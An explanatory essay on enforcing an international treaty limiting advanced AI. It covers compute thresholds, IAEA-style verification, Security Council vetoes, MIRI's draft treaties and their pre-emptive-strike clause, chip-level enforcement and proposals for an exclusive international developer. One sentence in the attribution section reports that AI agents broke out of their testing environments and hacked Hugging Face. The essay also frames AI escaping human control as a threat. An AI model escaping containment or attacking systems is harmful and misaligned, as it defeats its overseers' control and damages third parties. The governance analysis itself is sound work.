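# Enforcing an international AI agreement: through states, or through an international developer's own lead

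## What enforcing an international AI agreement involves

An international AI agreement would be a treaty in which states promise to limit the development of the most powerful AI. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have proposed many since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals. They address the danger that people will use AI to mount cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and the danger that AI systems will malfunction, in the worst case by escaping human control. Experts disagree about how likely that worst case is. The proposers want a treaty, not just national laws, because the supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, the harms would too, and competing states may neglect safety.

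That competition may also lead a state to sign and cheat, or never sign, and a company to ignore its own government. Verification means finding a violation, and enforcement means acting to stop or reverse it. Proposals cover verification in much more detail than enforcement. For example, Scholefield and colleagues examine five processes that a treaty would need (scientific consensus, standards, audits, verification and incentives), but do not give enforcement its own heading.

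### From a violation to a response

In an invented case, states have agreed that nobody may train an AI system with more than 10²⁵ calculations unless an international body approves. (During training, a developer's chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the system's internal numbers until it performs well.) Ruritania, a party to the treaty, secretly starts a larger training run in a data centre it has declared as a weather-forecasting site. The run will take about three months.

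The first step is detection. In the fifth week, inspectors compare the site's electricity use with its declared work and notice that about ten thousand chips have run at full load, day and night, in a pattern that weather models do not produce. They ask to enter the building, but Ruritania refuses, which leaves them with a strong suspicion but no proof.

The next step is attribution, which means establishing who is responsible. The building is in Ruritania, but a private company may own the chips and rent them over the internet to a customer abroad. Governments already worry about such arrangements. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Cyberattacks show how hard attribution can be. Security Council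 Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that investigators who trace an attack to a particular machine may still not know who ordered it. To hold a state responsible, others must show that it controlled, funded or supported the operation, or at least knew of it and let it continue. A large data centre is easier to trace than a hacker, since it has an address and a power line. But with AI, it is also possible that nobody gave the order. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

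Then somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether it justifies a formal demand, trade sanctions or an attack. Ruritania's trading partners and allies will interpret the same evidence differently from its enemies, so the voting rule may matter as much as the evidence.

Last, somebody has to carry out the decision. Banks can freeze accounts, customs officers can hold chip shipments, and soldiers or saboteurs can disable the data centre. A body that can make decisions but has no banks, customs officers or soldiers of its own depends on governments that have them.

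Enforcement has to finish within the breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation to the moment when the violator has the forbidden capability. Here that is about three months, and the inspectors have used five weeks of it. If attribution, decision and response take longer than the seven weeks or so that remain, Ruritania will have a trained AI system with that capability. The system is a set of files that Ruritania can copy to other sites, so destroying the original data centre will no longer undo the violation.

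### Two designs for the international body

The number of these steps that an international body performs itself depends on its mandate, meaning the powers and duties that states give it by treaty. Two designs show how widely this can vary.

A verifier carries out inspections but has no means of enforcing the agreement itself. It handles detection and much of attribution, then reports its findings to governments, which decide how to respond and act alone or through the United Nations. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, follows this arrangement and leaves even sabotage and military strikes to states.

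An exclusive developer is an international body that alone may build AI above an agreed level. It still needs detection and attribution, because everyone else must stay below that level and some may not. Unlike other enforcers, it owns better AI systems than anyone else. The margin between its systems and the next best is its capability lead, and its supporters hope that this lead could discourage violators or let the body stop them without relying on states' armed forces. Its mandate would determine whether it could also decide on its own to act. If member governments must vote before the body acts against one of them, they will face the same argument as over Ruritania's file.

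Some proposals fall between these two approaches. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. This would move the decision to technical bodies, but someone else would still have to shut down a building whose owner refused to comply. They also describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint laboratory may train systems using more than 10²³ calculations, and no one, including the laboratory, may use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵. This ceiling would also limit the lead the laboratory could build.

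### Futile, costly or physically stopped

Enforcement can work in three ways, whoever carries it out. It can make a violation futile, so that a state that finishes a prohibited system gains nothing because others already have better systems and defences to match. It can make the violating state lose trade, credit and allies that are worth more to it than the system. Or someone can physically stop the violation by cutting the power, seizing the chips, corrupting the training run or bombing the site.

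Making a violation futile and penalizing it both work mainly as deterrents, by influencing a government's decision before it acts. (Strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment.) They fail against a government that miscalculates, or that expects so much from advanced AI that no sanction would outweigh the expected benefit. Sanctions are also slow, and one that takes two years to hurt does little about a three-month training run already under way. Physical action can work whatever Ruritania's leaders believe, but it requires access or weapons, has to happen before the run ends, and could start a war if used against a nuclear-armed state.

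Which of these would be enough depends on what the treaty is for. Making the violation futile is enough if the worry is that Ruritania will gain an advantage over its neighbours. It is not enough if the worry is that Ruritania will lose control of what it builds, because everyone would then suffer whether or not Ruritania profits, as with a leak from a laboratory. If deterrence fails in that case, somebody has to stop the training or contain the system afterwards.

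### Inspectors, the Security Council and the veto

Much thinking about verifiers starts from nuclear energy. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024) report in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that the search for a single institution had faded within a year, and that many observers came to expect several overlapping ones. The IAEA is still worth studying in detail because it has a working procedure for taking an inspector's finding to the Security Council.

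Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, the checks by which the agency verifies that they do not divert nuclear energy to weapons (VCDNP 2022). Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". It must also report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

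The duty to report therefore begins only when the Board makes a finding, which takes a majority of the governors voting. No governor has a veto, but a majority can be slow to act. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 (UK government, 2025) and voted to report it to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The Board's own penalties are weak. It can curtail or suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. When the statute was written in 1956, the agency was expected to supply fuel and equipment, so it would have something to take back. These measures have little effect on a state that has built its own plant. An AI verifier would be as weak unless it controlled something that states want, such as access to chips or to approved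 AI systems.

Stronger measures come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Security Council decides whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council could apply the term to secret AI training if its members agreed. France took a step in that direction in September 2026, when it argued that advanced AI belongs before the Council because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. The Council has used it to tie sanctions to inspectors' work. Its resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, made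 the end of earlier sanctions depend on a report from the IAEA. Article 42 allows military action if the Council judges that peaceful measures would not suffice or have failed. The Council has no army because states never concluded the agreements that would have put forces at its disposal, so in practice it authorises willing governments to act.

A substantive decision of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. An abstention is not a veto. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on coercive measures under Chapter VII. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could therefore each veto coercive measures against themselves, and Ruritania could avoid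 them if one permanent member reliably supported it. Other states could still impose their own trade sanctions. Without the Council's authority, they could lawfully use force only in self-defence, and it is hard to argue that having a building full of chips amounts to an armed attack.

### Why most proposals control computing power

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can measure both. Algorithms and data are harder to track because anyone can copy them with almost no effort. Chips are easier to track, so most proposals for AI agreements limit computing power, or "compute". Scholefield and colleagues borrow a phrase to describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are visible and use a great deal of electricity. The chip supply chain is concentrated, so a handful of suppliers can refuse a customer. Inspectors can express a training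 run as a single number, the count of arithmetical operations (FLOP) used. That number gives some indication of danger because systems trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws.

Suppose a modern AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If Ruritania's run needs three times as many operations, it would take the same chips about 87 days.

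The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹ operations (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10²³ (Bilge), 10²⁴ (Robert Trager and others) and 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). The EU's AI Act also presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. On the assumptions above, one chip reaches the lowest limit in a month, a hundred chips reach Bilge's and a thousand reach Trager's. A low limit catches more, but a single chip in an office gives inspectors almost nothing to detect, and the case for controlling compute depended on detection.

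Any fixed limit also becomes outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review the figure at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computing used to refine and run a system after its main training. Scaling laws are observations rather than laws of nature, and the proposals' defenders mostly treat a compute limit as an "initial filter" for finding systems that deserve a closer look.

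### International AI bodies in late 2026

None of the international bodies concerned with AI in late 2026 can enforce a limit on its development. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives governments common evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can speak. Addressing the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres still described "credible and independent oversight" as something to work towards, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes that the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced AI on 23 September, and that an informal expert group on technology first met on 18 November. Latvia, which held the Council's presidency in November, said that the Council did not intend to write global AI rules and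 that the task belonged to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

The United States and China agreed separately in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (both governments are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). On the same day, Trump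 told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). An incident channel may help with detection and attribution, but only if the government with something to report chooses to use it.

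## A verification body that leaves enforcement to states

Like the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects and reports but leaves serious penalties to others. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) describes how both bodies depend on the Security Council and on governments, especially the most powerful ones. In 2021, for example, the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia blocked anything stronger. There are good reasons to build an AI verifier the same way, even though this dependence looks like a defect.

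One argument for leaving enforcement to states is that a verification body's findings are only useful if governments that distrust each other believe them. Inspectors who could also order an attack would have a stake in what they found, and a suspected government would have more reason to keep them out. Other governments might also hesitate to share secret intelligence with them. Inspectors without weapons can do less damage if one country gains control of their agency, and they don't need weapons if member states already have armies, customs services and spies.

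The strongest reason to leave enforcement to states is that an exclusive developer has to build the world's most advanced AI before its lead can deter anyone. If the main danger is that nobody can control such a system, the developer would create the danger it was set up to prevent. A verifier can work with cameras, electricity meters and people, without building advanced AI. An exclusive developer would need a verifier too because, as Wasil points out, confining research to one international laboratory requires a way to detect projects elsewhere.

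### MIRI's two texts

MIRI has published two detailed plans of this kind, which are easy to confuse because they share much of their wording. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* ("the treaty draft" below) accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published the other plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ("the November agreement" below), in November 2025.

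Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Further training of existing AI systems may use at most 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues add this lower limit because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The main limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

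Both texts also require states to put every large group of AI chips in a declared, monitored building. A group is large if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. (Scher's August 2025 talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gave a limit of eight.) At full rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred thousand reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so inspectors need to be at a site that size before a run starts.

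Better algorithms would soon weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Both texts therefore restrict research on better algorithms and chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, but Scher said in his talk that he was not sure this would succeed.

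The texts differ most in who makes decisions.

| | Treaty draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Voting | Majority on most matters, with no veto | Unanimity |
| Inspecting body | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body; either Council member can veto its decisions |
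| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The agency reviews them; 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Details of declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Any party can block them | The Council adopts them alone |

The technical body in the November treaty draft is closer to a pure verifier. Some of its inspectors represent the United States and China, the two governments most able to use force, and it must give those governments everything it learns, including a register of where each country keeps its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues want chips in few places partly because that makes them easier to disable. The register would therefore also serve as a list of targets, and a government that feared attack would have a reason to leave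 sites off it. Scher and colleagues accept the body's close ties to the two governments because they doubt that either would rely on anyone else's assurance about the other.

### From a complaint to sanctions

Ruritania's secret run, at 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, would exceed MIRI's limit on the third day. Suppose another party complains in the fifth week, when inspectors notice the electricity use. Under both texts, Ruritania has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Ruritania must open the building within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.

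If the Council votes promptly, inspectors could enter about a week after the complaint, with roughly six weeks of the run left. But the members of the inspection team need Ruritania's approval, and Ruritania may refuse entry again.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, require Ruritania to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Protective Actions cover sabotage, seizure and military strikes by states.

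Unlike the IAEA, the agency would control access to something most states want. Under the treaty draft, members may transfer AI chips only with the agency's authorisation, and the agency would normally refuse transfers to non-members. Members must also switch off chips whose use the agency cannot verify. These rules give most states a reason to join and comply, but they have less effect on a state that makes its own chips or has hidden a stockpile. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

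They also considered destroying the world's AI chips. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips well enough, and because people would lose the use of existing AI. With the chips left intact, a government could defy the treaty using hardware it already has, and others might have only weeks to respond.

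### Article XII, clause by clause

*Article XII*, which is nearly identical in the two texts, contains the rules for Protective Actions. Any member state may take such action alone, without a Council vote or a finding by the inspectors. The target can be a government or a private group, inside or outside the treaty.

The acting state needs "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or "imminently intends" to carry out, forbidden work aimed at superintelligence. It judges that evidence itself, and nobody else has to confirm it first. A definition in Article II makes the test easier to meet because it requires parties to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser would have to show that Ruritania had exceeded the limit, but not what Ruritania was trying to build.

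Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. A state should first try other approaches, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. These are only examples, and a state that does appeal does not need the Council's consent, so a veto would not stop it from acting. In emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a state can skip all of these steps. Since a training run may take only weeks, this exception could easily become the norm.

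The acting state may hack the project, seize chips or bomb the site, as long as the action is necessary and proportionate. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not annex territory, occupy it permanently, take resources or overthrow the government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

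A state's enforcement action must stop when the inspecting body certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips, or when the acting state decides the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond as it would to any other violation. That might make governments more careful, but the review comes after the data centre has been destroyed.

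Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence depends on governments knowing in advance what will happen. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for deterrence in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website. They expect most leaders to comply out of fear for their own lives. They argue that even a leader who thought the danger was exaggerated would hesitate to defy, say, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom together. They accept that enforcement might lead to war if the violator chose to escalate.

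The argument is persuasive for a united coalition, but Article XII does not require one. A neighbour with an old grudge against Ruritania could invoke the article on evidence that nobody else found convincing.

### Whether the UN Charter permits pre-emptive action

Article XII opens with the claim that states have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that the speed and scale of the threat may require them to use it pre-emptively. The treaty draft includes a warning that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", and the self-defence claim is one of the draft's weakest points.

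Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to imminent attacks. They often cite a test from the 1837 *Caroline* incident between Britain and the United States, which requires the need to act to be instant and overwhelming, with no time for deliberation. Far fewer accept force against a danger that is still developing. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, which Israel had defended on such grounds.

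An AI training run is even harder to fit into the law of self-defence. Ruritania may have no intention of attacking anyone. If the fear is that it will lose control of its system, the danger is closer to a reactor accident than to an invasion, and self-defence is a response to attacks. The timing doesn't fit either, because "imminently" in Article XII refers to the start of forbidden AI work, while the legal test is whether an attack is imminent. A run that barely exceeds 10²⁴ operations might be years away from superintelligence.

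MIRI's best reply would be that there may be no later opportunity to act. Some governments and lawyers, mainly in debates about terrorism, argue that a threat can count as imminent when waiting would forfeit the last chance to stop it. Nobody could defend themselves against a hostile superintelligence once it exists, so the last chance must come before then. This is a serious argument, but it requires evidence that a particular project is about to produce such a system. Article II relies on an assumption instead of that evidence, and other states have no duty to share the assumption.

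The claim is somewhat stronger against a state that has joined. A government can consent to foreign military action on its own territory, and it arguably does so in advance by ratifying Article XII. Lawyers disagree about whether that consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the strike. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations in other treaties, so Article XII cannot make a strike lawful if it breaches Article 2(4). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. Most lawyers consider the ban on aggression to be such a norm.

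Article XII adds nothing against a state that never signed the treaty. The Vienna Convention codifies the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. If Ruritania had not joined, it would break no promise by training its system. It also would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate, and if members bombed Ruritania, it could claim self-defence and call on its allies.

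MIRI applies the same approach to states that leave. They must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable their large chip clusters, and they remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also cite the Council's powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for Article XII. Those powers do reach states outside a particular treaty, but they belong to the Council, and Article XII allows action without the Council's consent.

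MIRI's plain-language *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the agreement acknowledges a right to act that states already have. If they do have it, Article XII mainly adds procedures and restraints, which could be useful. If they don't, a treaty among some states cannot create that right against states that haven't joined. The legally secure way to bind all states would be a Security Council resolution under Chapter VII, which any permanent member could veto.

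Legal limits would not physically prevent a strike. Scher and colleagues observe that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. But legality affects which governments will help and whether the target's allies regard the strike as enforcement or the start of a war. Most milder measures, such as refusing to sell chips, raise far fewer legal problems.

### When the violator is the United States or China

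Under the November agreement, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, declare a violation or call for sanctions only if both the United States and China agree. An accused member keeps its vote, so if either country ran a secret project, it could block all of these decisions. Either could also block them to protect a friendly country.

The same rule weakens the review of Protective Actions. The Council could not condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed, but a smaller country that carried out an identical strike would have no such protection.

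China would still have its own evidence. Its inspectors would be present at declared American training runs, the technical body would have to give China all its data, and Chinese intelligence services would keep looking for undeclared sites. This resembles the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side checked the other and could stop complying if the other cheated. In 2019, for example, the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of violations. If China responded to American cheating in the same way, it would restart the race that the AI agreement was meant to end. China could also invoke Article XII and attack an American data centre without the Council's approval, but that would mean attacking a nuclear power.

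The treaty draft handles this case better on paper. Article III gives each of the 15 Council members one vote, so a majority could find the United States in violation over its objection. No one could force the United States to comply, but other governments could base sanctions on a shared official finding. The November agreement gives up that benefit, a main reason for having a separate inspector.

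Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council by saying that it reflects where power over AI lies and that a small group can change the rules quickly. But the United States and China could together raise the training limit, or rewrite the whole agreement, while every other member could only make suggestions. The treaty draft uses majority voting, which either country might not accept.

They also mention ways to give each power more direct leverage over the other. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in large chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. Or chips could need regular licences from several governments to keep working. They leave both ideas out of their draft, but other researchers have worked out in some detail how chips might enforce an agreement.

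### Rules that the chips enforce

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could give other countries trustworthy information about what a chip has computed, and could restrict what the chip does next.

States could use the processor in two ways. In a verification-based agreement, it only provides evidence. If the evidence shows a violation, or if a state stops providing it, other governments retaliate, perhaps by abandoning the limits themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chip blocks forbidden computations. For example, it might block the training of any model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. Ruritania's run would never start, so nobody would need to prove who had ordered it, vote on sanctions or bomb the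 building. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could not simply switch off the rules on chips it already owned. It would have to make new chips without the processor, which would give others time to react.

Whoever can change the rules therefore has great power. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie suggest, the chip accepts new rules only if every "approver" has signed them with a secret cryptographic key. The approvers would be a small group of major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one key. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months. A majority of approvers could extend the existing rules, so one government could not make them lapse by refusing to sign.

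The chips keep enforcing the existing rules unless all the approvers agree to change them, so a violator cannot escape the rules by voting no, whereas a veto in MIRI's Council blocks action against a violator. The disadvantage of requiring unanimity here is that any approver can also block stricter rules. The most risk-tolerant government would then determine how quickly the rules tighten, which matters if better algorithms keep making a given number of operations more dangerous.

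Chips also have technical limits. They can count operations, but they often cannot tell whether someone will use the results to cure a disease or cause one. A state that owns the chips can spend years trying to break into them, and Scher warned that current chips are not secure enough to withstand this. To protect manufacturing, Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But stealing a powerful model might require only one. Inspectors would still have to look for tampering and for large stocks of ordinary chips, so this system would reduce the verifier's work without replacing it.

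Aarne and Petrie compare the stability of the two kinds of agreement using a simple model of two rival blocs. Each bloc can keep the agreement, which preserves the balance of power, or break it and race for dominance, which risks a catastrophe that harms both. They find that a perceived catastrophe risk of about 10 per cent can be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement, if winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the existing balance and breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning.

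A rough calculation shows how the risk of catastrophe affects the incentive to cheat. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is *c*, and cheating otherwise has a 75 per cent chance of bringing victory, then cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − *c*), which falls below 1 once *c* exceeds about 11 per cent. That threshold rises to about 56 per cent if leaders think victory is worth three times the existing balance. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance, and doubts the warnings, would still be tempted to cheat.

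Aarne and Petrie also think verification backed by retaliation is better at limiting the head start that a cheat gains. If one side breaks a verification-based agreement, the other can respond at once. Under a ruleset built into the chips, a state that secretly learned to bypass the restrictions could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. It could also refuse to sign the update that would free those rivals. The ruleset would be safer if a cheat could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could retaliate, but in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible.

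Aarne and Petrie's comparison is mainly about governments that weigh costs and benefits. Like other deterrents, the threat of retaliation can fail if a leader miscalculates, whereas a chip that blocks the computation doesn't depend on the leader's judgment. They suggest combining the two approaches, with chips blocking certain especially dangerous kinds of training outright and states verifying safety tests for other powerful models.

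Operating licences would give governments more direct power over each other's chips, but the great powers would have to decide who could withhold them. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which a licence from any one major state keeps a chip running. This protects users against abuse, since they would lose service only if all the major states agreed to withhold licences, but the United States could keep licensing its own chips while it broke the agreement. If chips instead needed a licence from every major state, China could stop the American violation, but it could also shut down American AI services during a trade dispute.

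## An exclusive international developer that enforces through its lead

The case for an exclusive developer starts from the hope that its lead would make violations futile. Ruritania's secret training run would produce an AI system that was outdated by the time the run ended. If Ruritania's leaders expected this, they might never start, and the body would not have to wait for a vote.

A single developer would also have less reason to hurry. Companies and countries in a race risk letting a rival go first if they test a system for another six months, while a developer with no close rival can take that time. The extra time could matter most if AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, because their abilities might then grow very quickly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, just when people most need to check what they have built.

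Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that a single violation involving advanced AI might leave the violator too strong to punish. This is a particular problem for agreements that rely on retaliation. If an international developer were already well ahead, a violator could not gain that advantage by cheating.

### A monopoly that states enforce

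*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, although authors differ on exactly what qualifies.

Many proposals at the time relied on auditors to test a system after its developer had trained it. Hausenloy and colleagues thought testing then could be too late, because a system's abilities might improve rapidly during training. They wanted people to watch every advanced training run from the start and abort it at signs of danger, which they thought required one tightly controlled facility. Runs above about 10²⁴ operations would be illegal everywhere else. MIRI later chose the same limit for its ban, and Ruritania's run would use thirty times as many operations.

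Member states would do all the enforcing. They would order cloud-computing companies to block oversized runs, and would check that other members did the same. They would also refuse chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed whether a moratorium was politically feasible or which laws would enforce it. They imagined the United States and a few other countries beginning with national bans and building a treaty on them. They did not explain what members should do about a country that made its own chips and carried on.

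Hausenloy and colleagues also did not claim that MAGIC's AI would deter anyone. MAGIC might not even have the best AI. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for equally capable designs that it could prove safe. It would slowly build stronger ones only after that, and would stop and wait if it lacked a proof. In a footnote, they conceded that the safer designs they had in mind could not compete with conventional "black box" systems that had more computing power. A violator that scaled up conventional methods might therefore overtake MAGIC.

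*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends MAGIC, relies on a global cap on computing power to let the consortium do its research without getting caught in a race. In both papers, then, the moratorium protects MAGIC. Neither paper says that MAGIC's superior AI would enforce the moratorium, and that idea fits the design badly because Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to isolate MAGIC's computers from the internet. An isolated AI system could not search for hidden data centres abroad or disable them.

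### Buying a lead and sharing the proceeds

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a plan for building a lead deliberately. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He presents the plan as work in progress. The paper's publisher is Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that the organisation does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

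MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. He thinks most of the benefit of an international project would come from the project having at least a short-lived monopoly on AGI and from no single country ending up in control of superintelligence.

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and companies could buy a stake and join later, but the companies would have no votes. The United States would hold just over half the votes, and its partners could block only the most important decisions.

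The draft treaty lets members train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the organisation approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, so Ruritania's run would be legal. Exceeding it within a month would take about a million chips of the kind Ruritania used, so inspectors would have few sites to watch. However, states could build much more powerful AI without breaking any rule.

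The organisation would hire one or more existing companies to develop its AI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the project to be "decisively ahead" so that it can go slowly at crucial moments, and he also hopes that huge runs would attract the companies. He does not present the larger runs as a way to defeat violators. If the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold larger run gives about the same advantage as two years of better algorithms. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments would easily agree to spend $10 trillion on one ten times larger.

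His actual enforcement mechanism is economic. A country outside the organisation is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not trained models above the limit without permission, and has not attacked members, including by hacking. It can then use the organisation's AI cheaply over the internet, trade in products made with AI and receive a share of the profits. Members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that loses its good standing loses all of this, and members cut it out of AI-related trade. Under the draft, the organisation needs a two-thirds majority both to decide a country's standing and to enforce its agreements. The plan therefore avoids a vote only if the lead or the promised benefits discourage the violation.

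### A head start in place of inspections

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the most explicit argument for enforcing an agreement through the developer's lead. Their paper, also published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares three kinds of agreement that might restrain states' military use of AI.

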